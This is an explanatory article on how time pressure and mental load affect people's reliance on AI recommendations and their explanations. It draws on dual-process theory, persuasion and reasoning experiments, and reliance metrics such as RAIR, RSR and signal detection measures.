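# How people judge AI explanations under time pressure and mental load: the dual-process account and its evidence

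## Two ways of judging a machine's advice

AI systems that help people decide about loans, diagnoses or job applicants often give a reason for each recommendation. Designers hope the reason will help people catch the system's mistakes. That depends on how people process the reason, and the best-known account of this comes from dual-process theory, a family of ideas in the psychology of reasoning. It holds that people judge either by quick shortcuts or by slower, effortful analysis, and that they rely more on shortcuts when they are hurried or mentally busy.

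Suppose a bank clerk has thirty seconds to accept or overrule an AI's recommendation on a loan. The screen shows "reject", a confidence of 91 per cent and three reasons: irregular income, two late payments and a short time in the current job. The clerk might check these reasons against the file, find that the late payments are six years old and that the income looks irregular only because the applicant is a teacher whose school doesn't pay over the summer, and overrule the system. This is *analytic processing*, which means working through the content of the advice and its explanation. The clerk might instead accept the recommendation because it comes with several well-written reasons and a high percentage. This is *heuristic processing*, which means judging by a shortcut without working through the content. The surface signals it relies on, such as length, fluency and stated confidence, are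 called *cues*. The thirty-second limit is a form of *load*, which is anything that leaves less time or mental capacity for a judgment.

A cue can be a good guide if the system is right about nine times in ten when it shows 91 per cent. The bank's records don't show which kind of processing a clerk used, because the click that accepts sound advice is the same whether the clerk checked the advice first or read only the percentage.

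### Where the distinction comes from

The psychologist Peter Wason devised reasoning puzzles that most people get wrong. In the best known, the four-card selection task, people see four cards and an "if … then" rule and must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. According to *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016), Wason's puzzles led to the first dual-process theory of reasoning, which he and Jonathan Evans published in 1975. They proposed that one process picked the cards and another produced the reasons people gave for their choices, so the reasons were largely rationalisations. In a later experiment to test this, separate groups had to justify different solutions to the same problem, each presented as the correct one. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given, and they were generally confident in those reasons.

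Social psychologists drew a similar distinction when studying persuasion, which is closer to the clerk's situation. In 1980 Shelly Chaiken separated systematic processing, in which people weigh a message's arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they rely on simple rules such as "experts are usually right". Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, set out in full in 1986, has a central route to persuasion through the arguments and a peripheral route through cues such as the source's appeal or the number of arguments. Which route people take depends on their motivation and ability to think the message through. An AI recommendation with stated reasons has a source, a claim and arguments, as a persuasive message does, so the theory applies to it easily. Cacioppo and Petty also developed a questionnaire to measure *need for cognition*, a personality trait defined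 by how much someone enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. The questionnaire measures inclination, so a person can score low and still be very good at analysis.

Keith Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 as neutral names for two clusters of properties that many theories shared, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made them famous in 2011. The labels suggest that the brain has a hasty part and a careful part. In *Two Systems in the Mind*, Kahneman (2012) rejected that reading, calling the systems "fictitious characters" with no distinctive home in the brain. He kept the names because people find it easier to think about agents than about abstract types of process. Stanovich and Evans stopped using the labels. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) explain that "System 1" sounds like one thing but covers many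 automatic processes, and that the pair of labels suggests exactly two underlying systems, which is more than most theorists want to claim. They prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2", which name kinds of processing without specifying the brain mechanisms behind them.

Their definition is narrower than the popular one. Type 2 processing depends on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information, and it lets them think about hypothetical situations. Type 1 processing runs by itself and needs no working memory. It supplies a default answer, and Type 2 processing may then intervene. The other features usually listed (fast or slow, unconscious or conscious, biased or correct) are at most typical of each type. Evans (2008) found these lists remarkably consistent across theories, but the features do not reliably occur together, which critics of dual-process theory have emphasized.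 In research on AI advice, a fast or wrong answer therefore does not prove that someone used a shortcut.

Kahneman illustrates the difference with arithmetic. The answer to 2 + 2 simply comes to mind, whereas 17 × 24 takes a series of steps, with partial products to remember. He also says that with many mental shortcuts, people answer an easier, related question instead of the hard one they face, often without noticing. The clerk's hard question is whether these three reasons justify turning this applicant down. A much easier question, which the clerk can answer at a glance, is whether they look like a proper explanation.

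### What experiments show people as an explanation

The word "explanation" covers different kinds of display, and the most common is highlighted features. A technique such as LIME estimates how strongly each word or data field pushed a model towards its answer, and the interface colours the words to match. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found highlighted features in eleven. Example-based explanations show similar past cases; the clerk would see earlier applicants and whether they repaid. Some systems state a rule, and others give a counterfactual, a change that would have reversed the recommendation, such as one more year in the job. The newest kind is the written rationale, a few sentences of prose from a language model.

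A careful reader can learn more from some of these displays than from others. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple classifier. One group saw LIME highlighting, which came from the classifier but could look senseless, as when it linked the word "is" with genuine reviews. Another group read fluent rationales by ChatGPT that had no connection to how the classifier worked. The experimenters gave ChatGPT a label and asked it to explain that label, so the same review could have received a rationale for the opposite one, much as participants in the reasoning experiment justified whichever solution they received.

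Reading an explanation closely helps a person tell good advice from bad only if bad advice comes with recognisably worse explanations, which it may not. Raees and Papangelis point to work on imperfect explanations, in which right advice comes with a wrong explanation or the reverse. If the explanations sound equally plausible for good and bad advice, an analytic reader can't use them to judge the advice and has to go back to the review itself. So when people in an experiment gain nothing from an explanation, the cause may be laziness or an uninformative explanation.

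### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people about it, while *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on advice, which they measure by counting how often people follow it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser in general but reject one suggestion.

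How much people say they trust or rely on an AI is only loosely connected to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reported reliance on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. The correlation with how often they used its explanations was weaker, at 0.26. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment with 200 participants, highlighting words changed what people did but barely changed their trust ratings, which were 4.45 on a seven-point scale without highlighting and 4.40 with it. A study that reports only trust scores therefore does not show whether people decided differently.

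### Counting good and bad reliance

According to Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), people complement an AI system when they follow its recommendations if and only if these are correct. More reliance is therefore not better in itself. Experiments show that people often fail to meet this standard, either by following wrong advice (*overreliance*) or by rejecting right advice (*underreliance*). *Discrimination* is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, regardless of how often they accept advice overall.

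Suppose the clerk decides twenty applications, each with one correct answer, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice. The advice is right on twelve applications and wrong on eight.

| AI's advice | Clerk's first answer | Cases | Clerk's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7 | Right in all 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | Switches to right in 2, stays wrong in 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | Stays right in 4, switches to wrong in 2 |
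| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Wrong in both |

The clerk's final answers agree with four of the eight pieces of wrong advice, an overreliance rate of 50 per cent, and disagree with three of the twelve correct pieces, an underreliance rate of 25 per cent. Comparing accuracy would not reveal either problem, because the clerk gets thirteen cases right both alone and with the AI. The advice corrected two errors and caused two others.

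The overreliance rate has a weakness, though. In two of those four cases the clerk had already made the same mistake without help. Schemmer and colleagues therefore set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agreed, and compute two ratios from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of a person's initial errors that right advice repairs. The clerk made five errors that the AI could have corrected and accepted the correction in two, so RAIR = 2/5 = 40 per cent.
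- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of initially right answers that a person keeps against wrong advice. The clerk held firm in four such cases out of six, so RSR = 4/6 = 67 per cent.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses the same pair of ratios alongside two cruder measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's (13 of 20 for the clerk), and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's side (4 of 11). Both measure reliance without considering whether the advice was good. Studies also define overreliance differently. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten take the older approach, which counts any wrong advice that a person ends up agreeing with, and ten take that of Schemmer and colleagues. Overreliance figures from the two groups are therefore not directly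 comparable.

RAIR and RSR have to be read together. In a yes-or-no task, 100 per cent minus RSR is the rate at which people abandon a right answer for wrong advice. The clerk switched in 40 per cent of the disagreements in which the AI was right and in 33 per cent of those in which it was wrong, so the clerk was only slightly better than indiscriminate. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants without explanations had an RSR of 72 per cent, which the paper takes as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But they switched 30 per cent of the time when switching was right (the RAIR) and 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they seem to have been reluctant to switch whether or not the advice was good. With highlighted words, RAIR rose to 39 per cent, while RSR, at 69 per cent, did not change significantly. The gap between the two switching rates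 therefore widened from about one and a half points to about eight. This is some evidence of better discrimination, but it is thin, because the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than highlighted features did, and a lower RSR than no explanation. People shown examples relied on the AI more, both when that helped and when it hurt. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The share of appropriate decisions can rise this way whenever an AI is right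 more often than wrong, because accepting slightly more of all its advice then adds more good decisions than bad ones.

Some judgments are numbers, and for these researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the clerk first sets a credit limit of 4,000, the AI suggests 6,000 and the clerk settles on 4,500, the weight is 500/2,000 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. A negative weight means they moved away from it, as the clerk would by dropping to 3,800. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54 per cent. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and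 many researchers change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can hide strong reactions. It also doesn't show whether the person was right to move, since the clerk's 0.25 would be a small mistake if 4,000 was the correct limit.

### Before or after the person's own answer

RAIR, RSR and the weight of advice all compare a person's first answer with their last one. Experimenters get the first answer through an *AI-second* procedure, in which the person answers alone, sees the advice, and then confirms or revises their answer. The design comes from older research on human advisers, where it is called the judge-advisor system. In an *AI-first* procedure, the person gets the advice before answering, usually on the screen from the start. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used AI-second and four used AI-first; some papers ran both.

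The clerk's screen is AI-first, as are many working tools, but most of the finer measurements come from experiments in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice. People who answer first have already done some thinking and have an answer to defend. Some designers ask for a first answer for this reason, as a form of *cognitive forcing*, meaning a design that interrupts quick acceptance. AI-first experiments avoid that side effect, but without a first answer they cannot distinguish a person whom the AI misled from one who would have erred anyway. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images without AI, then again two weeks later with an AI's predictions. This provides a baseline without asking for a fresh answer just before the advice, but it adds some noise, since a person's estimates of the same image can drift over two weeks with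 no AI involved.

### Time pressure and mental load

Load comes in two forms, which experimenters can impose separately. One is *time pressure*, a deadline, timer or penalty for slowness that makes people answer faster than they otherwise would. The hurrying is what matters, and people may hurry more than the clock requires. In some rounds, Haduong and Smith paid a bonus only for correct answers given within thirty seconds. Participants took about thirty seconds per review when untimed and about twenty when timed.

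*Mental load* is the demand on attention and working memory, whether from a second task, a hard problem or the explanation itself. Kahneman gives the example of a driver who tries to work out 17 × 24 while turning left into traffic and stops calculating because the turn takes all his attention. In the laboratory, the second task is often to remember a string of digits. Evans and Stanovich define analytic processing as processing that depends on working memory, so this kind of load impairs it directly by taking up that memory, whereas a deadline only limits how long the processing can continue. An experienced clerk might check three reasons against a file in fifteen seconds, yet with no time limit might read the whole explanation and take in none of it while a customer reads out an account number over the telephone.

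## How load should shift people from reasons to cues

Dual-process theorists predict that load interferes with some of the steps in checking a piece of advice much more than with others, not that a hurried person stops thinking.

### From first impression to final answer

The process begins with a first impression. The clerk sees "reject", 91 per cent and three tidy reasons, and rejection seems right before the clerk has opened the file. Forming this impression takes almost no effort, so load should barely affect it.

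Next, the clerk either notices that something is wrong or misses it. In the dual-process models of reasoning that Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) describe, people detect a conflict with their default answer before they try to override it. Here, the "two late payments" on the screen conflict with the dates in the file. Under time pressure, the clerk may accept the recommendation before reaching the dates. Under mental load, the clerk can read both facts and still not connect them, because a customer's account number may be taking up the working memory needed to hold the stated reason in mind while looking through the file.

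A doubt helps only if the clerk makes the effort to resolve it, which takes capacity and motivation. A deadline cuts this work short, a penalty for slowness also gives the clerk a reason not to start, and mental load takes up the capacity the work needs. The effects of time pressure and mental load overlap. In one line of persuasion research, distraction made people less sensitive to the quality of a message's arguments, and extra time to think removed that effect. So a second task works partly by slowing people down. The clerk also needs relevant knowledge. A clerk who doesn't know that some teachers go unpaid in summer could study the income figures for an hour without finding the mistake.

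The clerk finally keeps the first impression, rationalises it or overrides it. Overriding is the most demanding, because the clerk must hold back the first answer and work out a better one, and dual-process theorists assume that both draw on working memory. Rationalising also takes effort, but the clerk keeps the same answer, perhaps after thinking of reasons why six-year-old late payments still matter. People in Wason and Evans's reasoning experiment did something similar when they justified whichever solution they had been given. More thinking therefore doesn't always lead to more correction, and load may prevent some rationalising as well as useful checks.

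### Distraction and the strength of arguments

The experiment closest to the clerk's situation comes from research on persuasion. Psychologists had noticed that distracting people sometimes made them easier to persuade, and one explanation was that distracted listeners couldn't argue back. In 1976 Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock proposed that distraction interrupts both the hostile and the favourable thoughts a message would otherwise provoke. In their experiment, students listened to a message about tuition fees at their university, with either strong or weak arguments, while recording X's that flashed on a screen. The experimenters varied how often the X's appeared.

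As distraction increased, students agreed more with the weak message and less with the strong one. Consistent with the explanation, distracted students afterwards listed fewer objections to the weak arguments and fewer favourable thoughts about the strong ones.

If the same holds for AI advice, a distracted clerk will overrule badly argued rejections less often than an undistracted clerk, and will also find good explanations less convincing. The second effect is easy to forget because most discussion of AI advice is about people accepting too much. The analogy is limited because the students were forming an attitude on a question with no correct answer, and they heard the message at the speaker's pace, whereas the clerk can reread a sentence.

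### Reasoning with a deadline or a memory load

Psychologists have tested the mechanism more closely with logic problems, which have correct answers. In a typical experiment, people read two premises and decide whether a conclusion follows from them, regardless of whether it is true. When Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard tried this in 1983, people accepted 89 per cent of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56 per cent of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71 and 10 per cent. This tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is is called *belief bias*. A person can use believability without following the argument, just as the clerk can use a confidence score.

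In 2005, Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes compared people who judged such arguments under the usual conditions with people who had to answer within ten seconds. The deadline increased belief bias and reduced the number of logically correct decisions, both substantially. But time pressure does not have this effect on every kind of reasoning. In later experiments on "if … then" arguments, hurrying people made them draw fewer inferences of any kind but did not change the influence of belief.

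*Dual Processing in Reasoning* (De Neys, 2006) used a memory load instead. Its 308 participants, all first-year psychology students, each judged eight arguments. In four of them, logic and belief pointed to different answers. For example, the argument that whales can walk because all mammals can walk and whales are mammals is valid, but its conclusion is absurd. In the other four, belief led to the logically correct answer. One group had to remember a complicated pattern of four dots during each argument, another had to remember three dots in a row, and a third had nothing to remember. The first two groups saw their dots in a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds before each argument and had to reproduce the pattern after answering.

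The memory task made no difference when belief gave the right answer, but when belief and logic conflicted, students did worse as the load increased. De Neys had also measured each student's working memory. On the conflict problems, performance under the heaviest load was 13 per cent lower than with no load among students with the most capacity, 16 per cent lower in the middle group and 22 per cent lower among those with the least. The differences between these three drops were not statistically significant. Even the students with the most working memory seem to have done worse under load, which is a reason not to assume that able professionals would be unaffected.

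This is better evidence than the earlier finding that people with more working memory reason better, because the experimenter assigned the load at random. De Neys also argues that the load can't have just stopped students from understanding the text, because they would then have done worse on all eight problems. But a student who took in the short conclusion and not the premises could answer by believability alone and still get every no-conflict problem right. So the experiment shows that load stops people from using the argument, but it doesn't show whether they read it and failed to weigh it or never read it properly. Many experiments on AI explanations have the same uncertainty.

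### Accepting first and checking later

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues proposed a more radical mechanism, based on Baruch Spinoza's view that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, so that disbelief takes a second step. René Descartes, by contrast, thought that people can understand a claim first and then decide whether to believe it. If Spinoza was right, anything that interrupts people before the second step should leave them believing things they have been told are false.

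Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this in a task that looked like a study of language learning. Participants read statements about the meaning of unfamiliar words and learned whether each was true or false. On some trials, the experimenters interrupted them as they took this in. Interruption made people more likely to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. The asymmetry is interesting because ordinary forgetting should produce errors in both directions.

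Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, then tested how people use such information. Participants read reports about a criminal defendant and recommended a prison sentence. Some statements were marked as false, and these made the crime sound either worse or more excusable. Some participants also had to search for the number 5 in a string of digits crawling across the screen. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on rationality, participants without the digit task recommended an average of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Those with the digit task recommended 11.15 and 5.83 years, so the effect of the false statements grew from one year to more than five. In a third experiment, time pressure instead of a second task also led people to believe false information.

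Defenders of the Spinozan view rely most on the sentencing result. *Belief*, an essay defending the view, argues that people use information accepted under load as a premise in further reasoning, so the effect isn't only a fault of memory. If they are right, a clerk who merely reads "irregular income" in an AI's advice would start out believing it, and a busy clerk would often keep believing it.

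Later experiments weaken the general claim. Hasson and colleagues (2005) noticed that many of the original statements told people very little if they were false. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar word does *not* mean "star" still has little idea what it means. When the false version of a statement was informative, interruption no longer damaged people's memory that the statement was false. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, object instead that people already have some sense of how plausible most real-life claims are. An earlier report of this work, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019), describes a repeat of the language experiment with claims about the real world. People mistook false claims for true more often than true claims for false when the claims were plausible, but the pattern reversed when they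 were implausible. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, add that memory and guessing can each contribute to such a pattern, since someone who has forgotten how a plausible statement was marked may guess that it was true.

More likely, interrupted people fall back on whatever already seems plausible. A busy clerk would still be very vulnerable to errors that sound reasonable, and language models' explanations nearly always sound reasonable. There is much less reason to expect the clerk to accept an absurd explanation.

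### Three predictions for AI advice

On the dual-process account, people under load should accept more wrong advice when the advice supplies their first impression, as it does on the clerk's AI-first screen. In an AI-second experiment, people answer before they see the advice, so their own answer becomes the default. Load should make them keep that answer, so they might accept advice less often, whether it is right or wrong. An AI-first study and an AI-second study could therefore find opposite effects of load and both be consistent with the theory.

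The dual-process account also predicts that cues will influence people more under load. Suppose the clerk's system shows 91 per cent confidence on some applications and 60 per cent on others. The clerk will probably accept the high-confidence recommendations more often even without load, and load should widen the difference. It should also widen any difference in acceptance between long and short explanations, or between fluent and clumsy ones.

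The remaining prediction is that sound and flawed explanations will have the same effect under load. An experimenter could test this by keeping the recommendation, the confidence score and the length and style of the explanation fixed, and varying only whether the file supports the reasons given. Every clerk would read "two late payments this spring", but some would have a file that confirms it and others a file in which the payments are six years old. Clerks with time to spare should accept the recommendation more often when the file confirms the explanation, and under load this difference should shrink towards zero. Petty, Wells and Brock used the same design with a message about tuition instead of an AI's explanation.

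Only this last test shows directly whether people process the content, because if nothing but the soundness of the reasons varies, people must process the reasons to respond to it. Clerks might accept more wrong advice under load even if they read every word, because a clerk with less time for the file might rely more on a system that is usually right, which can be a reasonable way to save effort. People might also give cues more weight without having stopped reading. For example, load might widen the gap in acceptance between high- and low-confidence advice by ten percentage points while the gap between sound and flawed explanations stays the same.

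The test works only if unhurried people can spot the flaw. Otherwise, there is no difference for load to remove. The flawed explanation also mustn't look worse at a glance, because people could then reject it on a cue. Acceptance has to stay well away from 0 and 100 per cent, where differences shrink however people judge the explanation. Even then, as with De Neys's syllogisms, a difference that vanishes under load could mean that people skipped the text, or that they read it without comparing it with the file.

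### Worse judgment or readier acceptance

Overreliance can rise because people have become worse at telling right advice from wrong, or because they have become more willing to accept any advice. *Signal detection theory*, which engineers developed for radar operators trying to tell real blips from noise, distinguishes these two changes.

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the clerk some feeling of how well supported it is. Right advice feels better supported on average, but some wrong advice feels better supported than some right advice. The clerk accepts a recommendation when this feeling exceeds a personal threshold. *Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average feeling for right advice and the average for wrong advice. *Response bias*, written c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means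 the clerk leans towards accepting.

Both come from two acceptance rates. Let H be the share of right advice that the clerk accepts and F the share of wrong advice that the clerk accepts:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 40 per cent becomes −0.25. Suppose that without load the clerk accepts 80 per cent of right advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice. Then d′ = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, and c = −½ × (0.84 − 0.25), or about −0.29. The table compares these values with two invented outcomes under load.

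| Condition | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Load, case A | 70% | 65% | 0.14 | −0.45 |
| Load, case B | 93% | 65% | 1.09 | −0.93 |

Overreliance rises from 40 to 65 per cent in both cases, so they would look the same in a study that reported only this figure. In case A the clerk has almost stopped distinguishing good advice from bad, with d′ close to zero. The threshold has also moved a little towards acceptance, but the main change is poorer discrimination. The clerk accepts right advice less often than before, as one would expect if sound explanations have become less convincing. In case B the clerk distinguishes right advice from wrong exactly as well as before but accepts more of both.

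If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the clerk without load makes the right decision on 76 per cent of applications. Under load, this falls to 63 per cent in case A and rises to 81 per cent in case B. If the AI is right only half the time, load lowers the clerk's accuracy from 70 to 64 per cent in case B.

Case B also shows why subtracting one percentage from the other can mislead. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 40 points to 28, even though d′ has not changed. Psychologists have long argued over this point. In the 1983 belief-bias figures, the gap between acceptance of valid and invalid arguments was 46 points when the conclusion was unbelievable and only 18 when it was believable, and many researchers concluded that people reason harder about conclusions they dislike. In 2010 Chad Dube and colleagues objected that comparing raw gaps assumes a straight-line relation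 between H and F as people become readier to say "valid". Using confidence ratings, they found that the relation was curved and concluded that believability changed only people's response bias. Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen fitted another model to the same data and found that believability did affect reasoning accuracy. Dube's group replied that the rival model fitted better because it was more flexible.

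*The SDT model of belief bias* (2013) suggests that both sides may be partly right. Believability did affect accuracy in some conditions, but the effect disappeared under time pressure and among people with low cognitive capacity. This fits the idea that people give unwelcome conclusions extra scrutiny only when they have the time and capacity for it. Conclusions about how load affects people's judgments of AI advice can likewise depend on the statistical model. The formulas above assume that feelings of support are equally spread out for right and wrong advice. If they aren't, d′ can change even when only the threshold has moved.

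Even a real fall in d′ would not prove that people had stopped reading the explanation. The clerk tells good advice from bad partly by studying the file, and load interferes with that too. To test whether people still read the explanation, an experimenter has to vary its soundness.

### Are there really two kinds of processing?

Some psychologists reject the theory behind these predictions. In 2009, Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that two-system theories are conceptually unclear and rest on questionable methods and too little evidence. They also argued that a single system fits the findings equally well. In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that the features usually listed for each system often don't occur together. For example, an experienced typist types quickly and with little attention, but does so on purpose.

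Evans and Stanovich accept much of this as a criticism of the lists, but reply that their own narrower definition doesn't need them. They also separate types of processing from styles of thinking. People can think carefully, carelessly or anywhere in between, but Evans and Stanovich place this variation within analytic processing, so they don't count it as evidence against a second type. Their reply answers the complaint about unreliable lists but does less to answer Keren and Schul, because load would also impair a single process that works worse with fewer resources.

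Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed an alternative to the two-type account in 2011. They argue that people make both intuitive and deliberate judgments by applying rules, often the same ones. "If the system is 91 per cent confident, accept" and "if the late payments are old, ignore them" are both rules. On their account, people use whichever rules they can retrieve and apply with the capacity they have. A defender of two types can accept that both kinds of judgment follow rules and still ask whether applying them takes working memory.

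For AI advice, the two positions agree on most cases because explanations are usually harder to process than cues. They differ when the cue is harder to process. For example, a screen might show a three-word reason, "applicant is deceased", beside a complicated table of the system's past accuracy. On Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's view, load should make people use the table less, even though it is only a signal of quality, and should not affect their use of the reason, even though it is the content. A dual-process theorist could accept this result, but only by no longer equating content with analytic processing. On either view, load should reduce the use of whatever takes effort to process. The three predictions assume that the explanation takes more effort than the cues, so they may not hold when the reasons are very short.

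### Sound intuitions and the decision to think harder

A different challenge comes from within the dual-process tradition. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) abandons the assumption that certain answers are available only through deliberation, which he calls *exclusivity*. One of his examples is a choice between two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray has one red marble out of ten, and the large tray has nine out of a hundred. The small tray gives better odds, 10 per cent against 9, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. The traditional explanation is that people count the red marbles intuitively and can compare the ratios only by deliberating.

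Experiments have challenged that explanation. In one design, people first answer immediately, under a short deadline or while memorising something, and then answer again with no time limit. Many of their first answers are already correct. Thompson and colleagues (2018) report that judgments based on logic or probability can be as quick as judgments based on belief, and that people with high cognitive capacity do better on logic even under a deadline. It seems these people often have better intuitions, so they don't always need to correct bad ones.

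De Neys also reviews the load experiments, including his own, and finds that later studies and large replications have not always confirmed the early results. The effects look very small when researchers pool the evidence. In a 2019 meta-analysis of cooperation experiments, for instance, limiting people's deliberation increased generous choices by an average of 3.1 per cent. Because that result concerns cooperation, it doesn't disprove the drops of 13 to 22 per cent in the syllogism experiment, but it is a good reason not to apply those larger figures to AI advice.

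Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain how people notice a conflict. If the clerk could realize only by deliberating that the late payments are too old to matter, the clerk would have to deliberate to find the conflict that is supposed to start the deliberation. De Neys avoids this problem by supposing that several intuitions arise together. "Three solid reasons" and "this looks like an ordinary teacher's income" both come to mind without effort. If one is much stronger, the clerk goes along with it. If they are close in strength, the clerk feels uncertain and deliberates until the uncertainty falls.

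On this version, load mostly affects what happens after the doubt, and an experienced clerk may have sound doubts even in a hurry. The prediction that load makes people judge sound and flawed explanations more alike should then hold best for novices and for flaws that take several steps to find. The finding is consistent with Evans and Stanovich's theory, since neither of their defining features requires a logical answer to be slow. But the prediction that load shifts everyone from reasons to cues has to be narrowed to particular people and particular errors.

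It also becomes harder to infer how people were thinking from their answers. Evans and Stanovich describe a persistent fallacy, common to critics and supporters of dual-process theory, of blaming fast processing for all bad thinking and crediting slow processing with everything correct. Researchers who study AI advice commit this fallacy when they conclude that a person who followed a wrong recommendation didn't think. A clerk might spend the full thirty seconds on a fluent but false account of the applicant's income, check that each sentence follows from the one before, and then accept the rejection. The clerk would have made that mistake through slow, analytic thinking.

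## Surface signals that stand in for an explanation's content

Researchers can test a cue by changing it while keeping the advice the same, then measuring whether people's trust or decisions change. They have done this with the mere presence of a reason, stated confidence, and the length and style of the text. They have also studied what people assume about an adviser just because it is a machine. They did not also vary mental load in any of these experiments, so the results can show that people respond to cues, but not that people under load respond to them more.

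### Reasons with nothing in them

The classic experiment involved no AI. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had experimenters approach 120 adults who were about to use a university photocopier and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. The rest heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more.

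| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a large favour, the empty reason made no difference, and the real reason may have helped, but its effect was not statistically significant. Langer and colleagues argued that people follow a script in which any reason is enough for a small favour, and that they attend to what the reason says only when agreeing would inconvenience them. A large favour gives people more motive to listen but doesn't change their capacity to listen, which a second task would change. If the result carries over to AI, an empty explanation should work best on a clerk who cares little whether the decision is right.

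The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. For small favours, the whole effect of the empty reason is a difference of five people. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran several versions of the experiment and did not reproduce the result. People at the copier agreed less often when the asker gave a reason within their own control, such as not wanting to wait, than when the asker claimed to feel ill, so they had almost certainly taken in the content of the reason. A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of the original study, including 55 from 2023, and found that some were uncritical.

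*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with a mock diet app. Thirty people, ten in each group, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four out of ten did in both the group with empty explanations and the group with real ones. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

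With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of zero to four about one time in eleven. The empty explanations also had some content. People read that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The part about the algorithm gives no reason, but the promise of the best result is a claim about the salad. Those who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the presence of a reason. In the group with real explanations, those who chose the salad mentioned the system's high certainty, which is a different cue.

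Empty explanations had less effect in larger experiments. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, gave 189 people ten practice problems about the best age to start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, and then ten test problems without help. After each practice problem, one group read an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. Another group read a useful one, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments, and a third read none.

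The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, which fits the idea that people don't look past the surface. But in the test, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 after empty explanations and 2.9 after none, so at least some of them had learned from the content. Empty explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice than no explanations, although the researchers had expected them to. Everyone had seven and a half minutes for each set of ten problems, so the study can't show the effect of time pressure.

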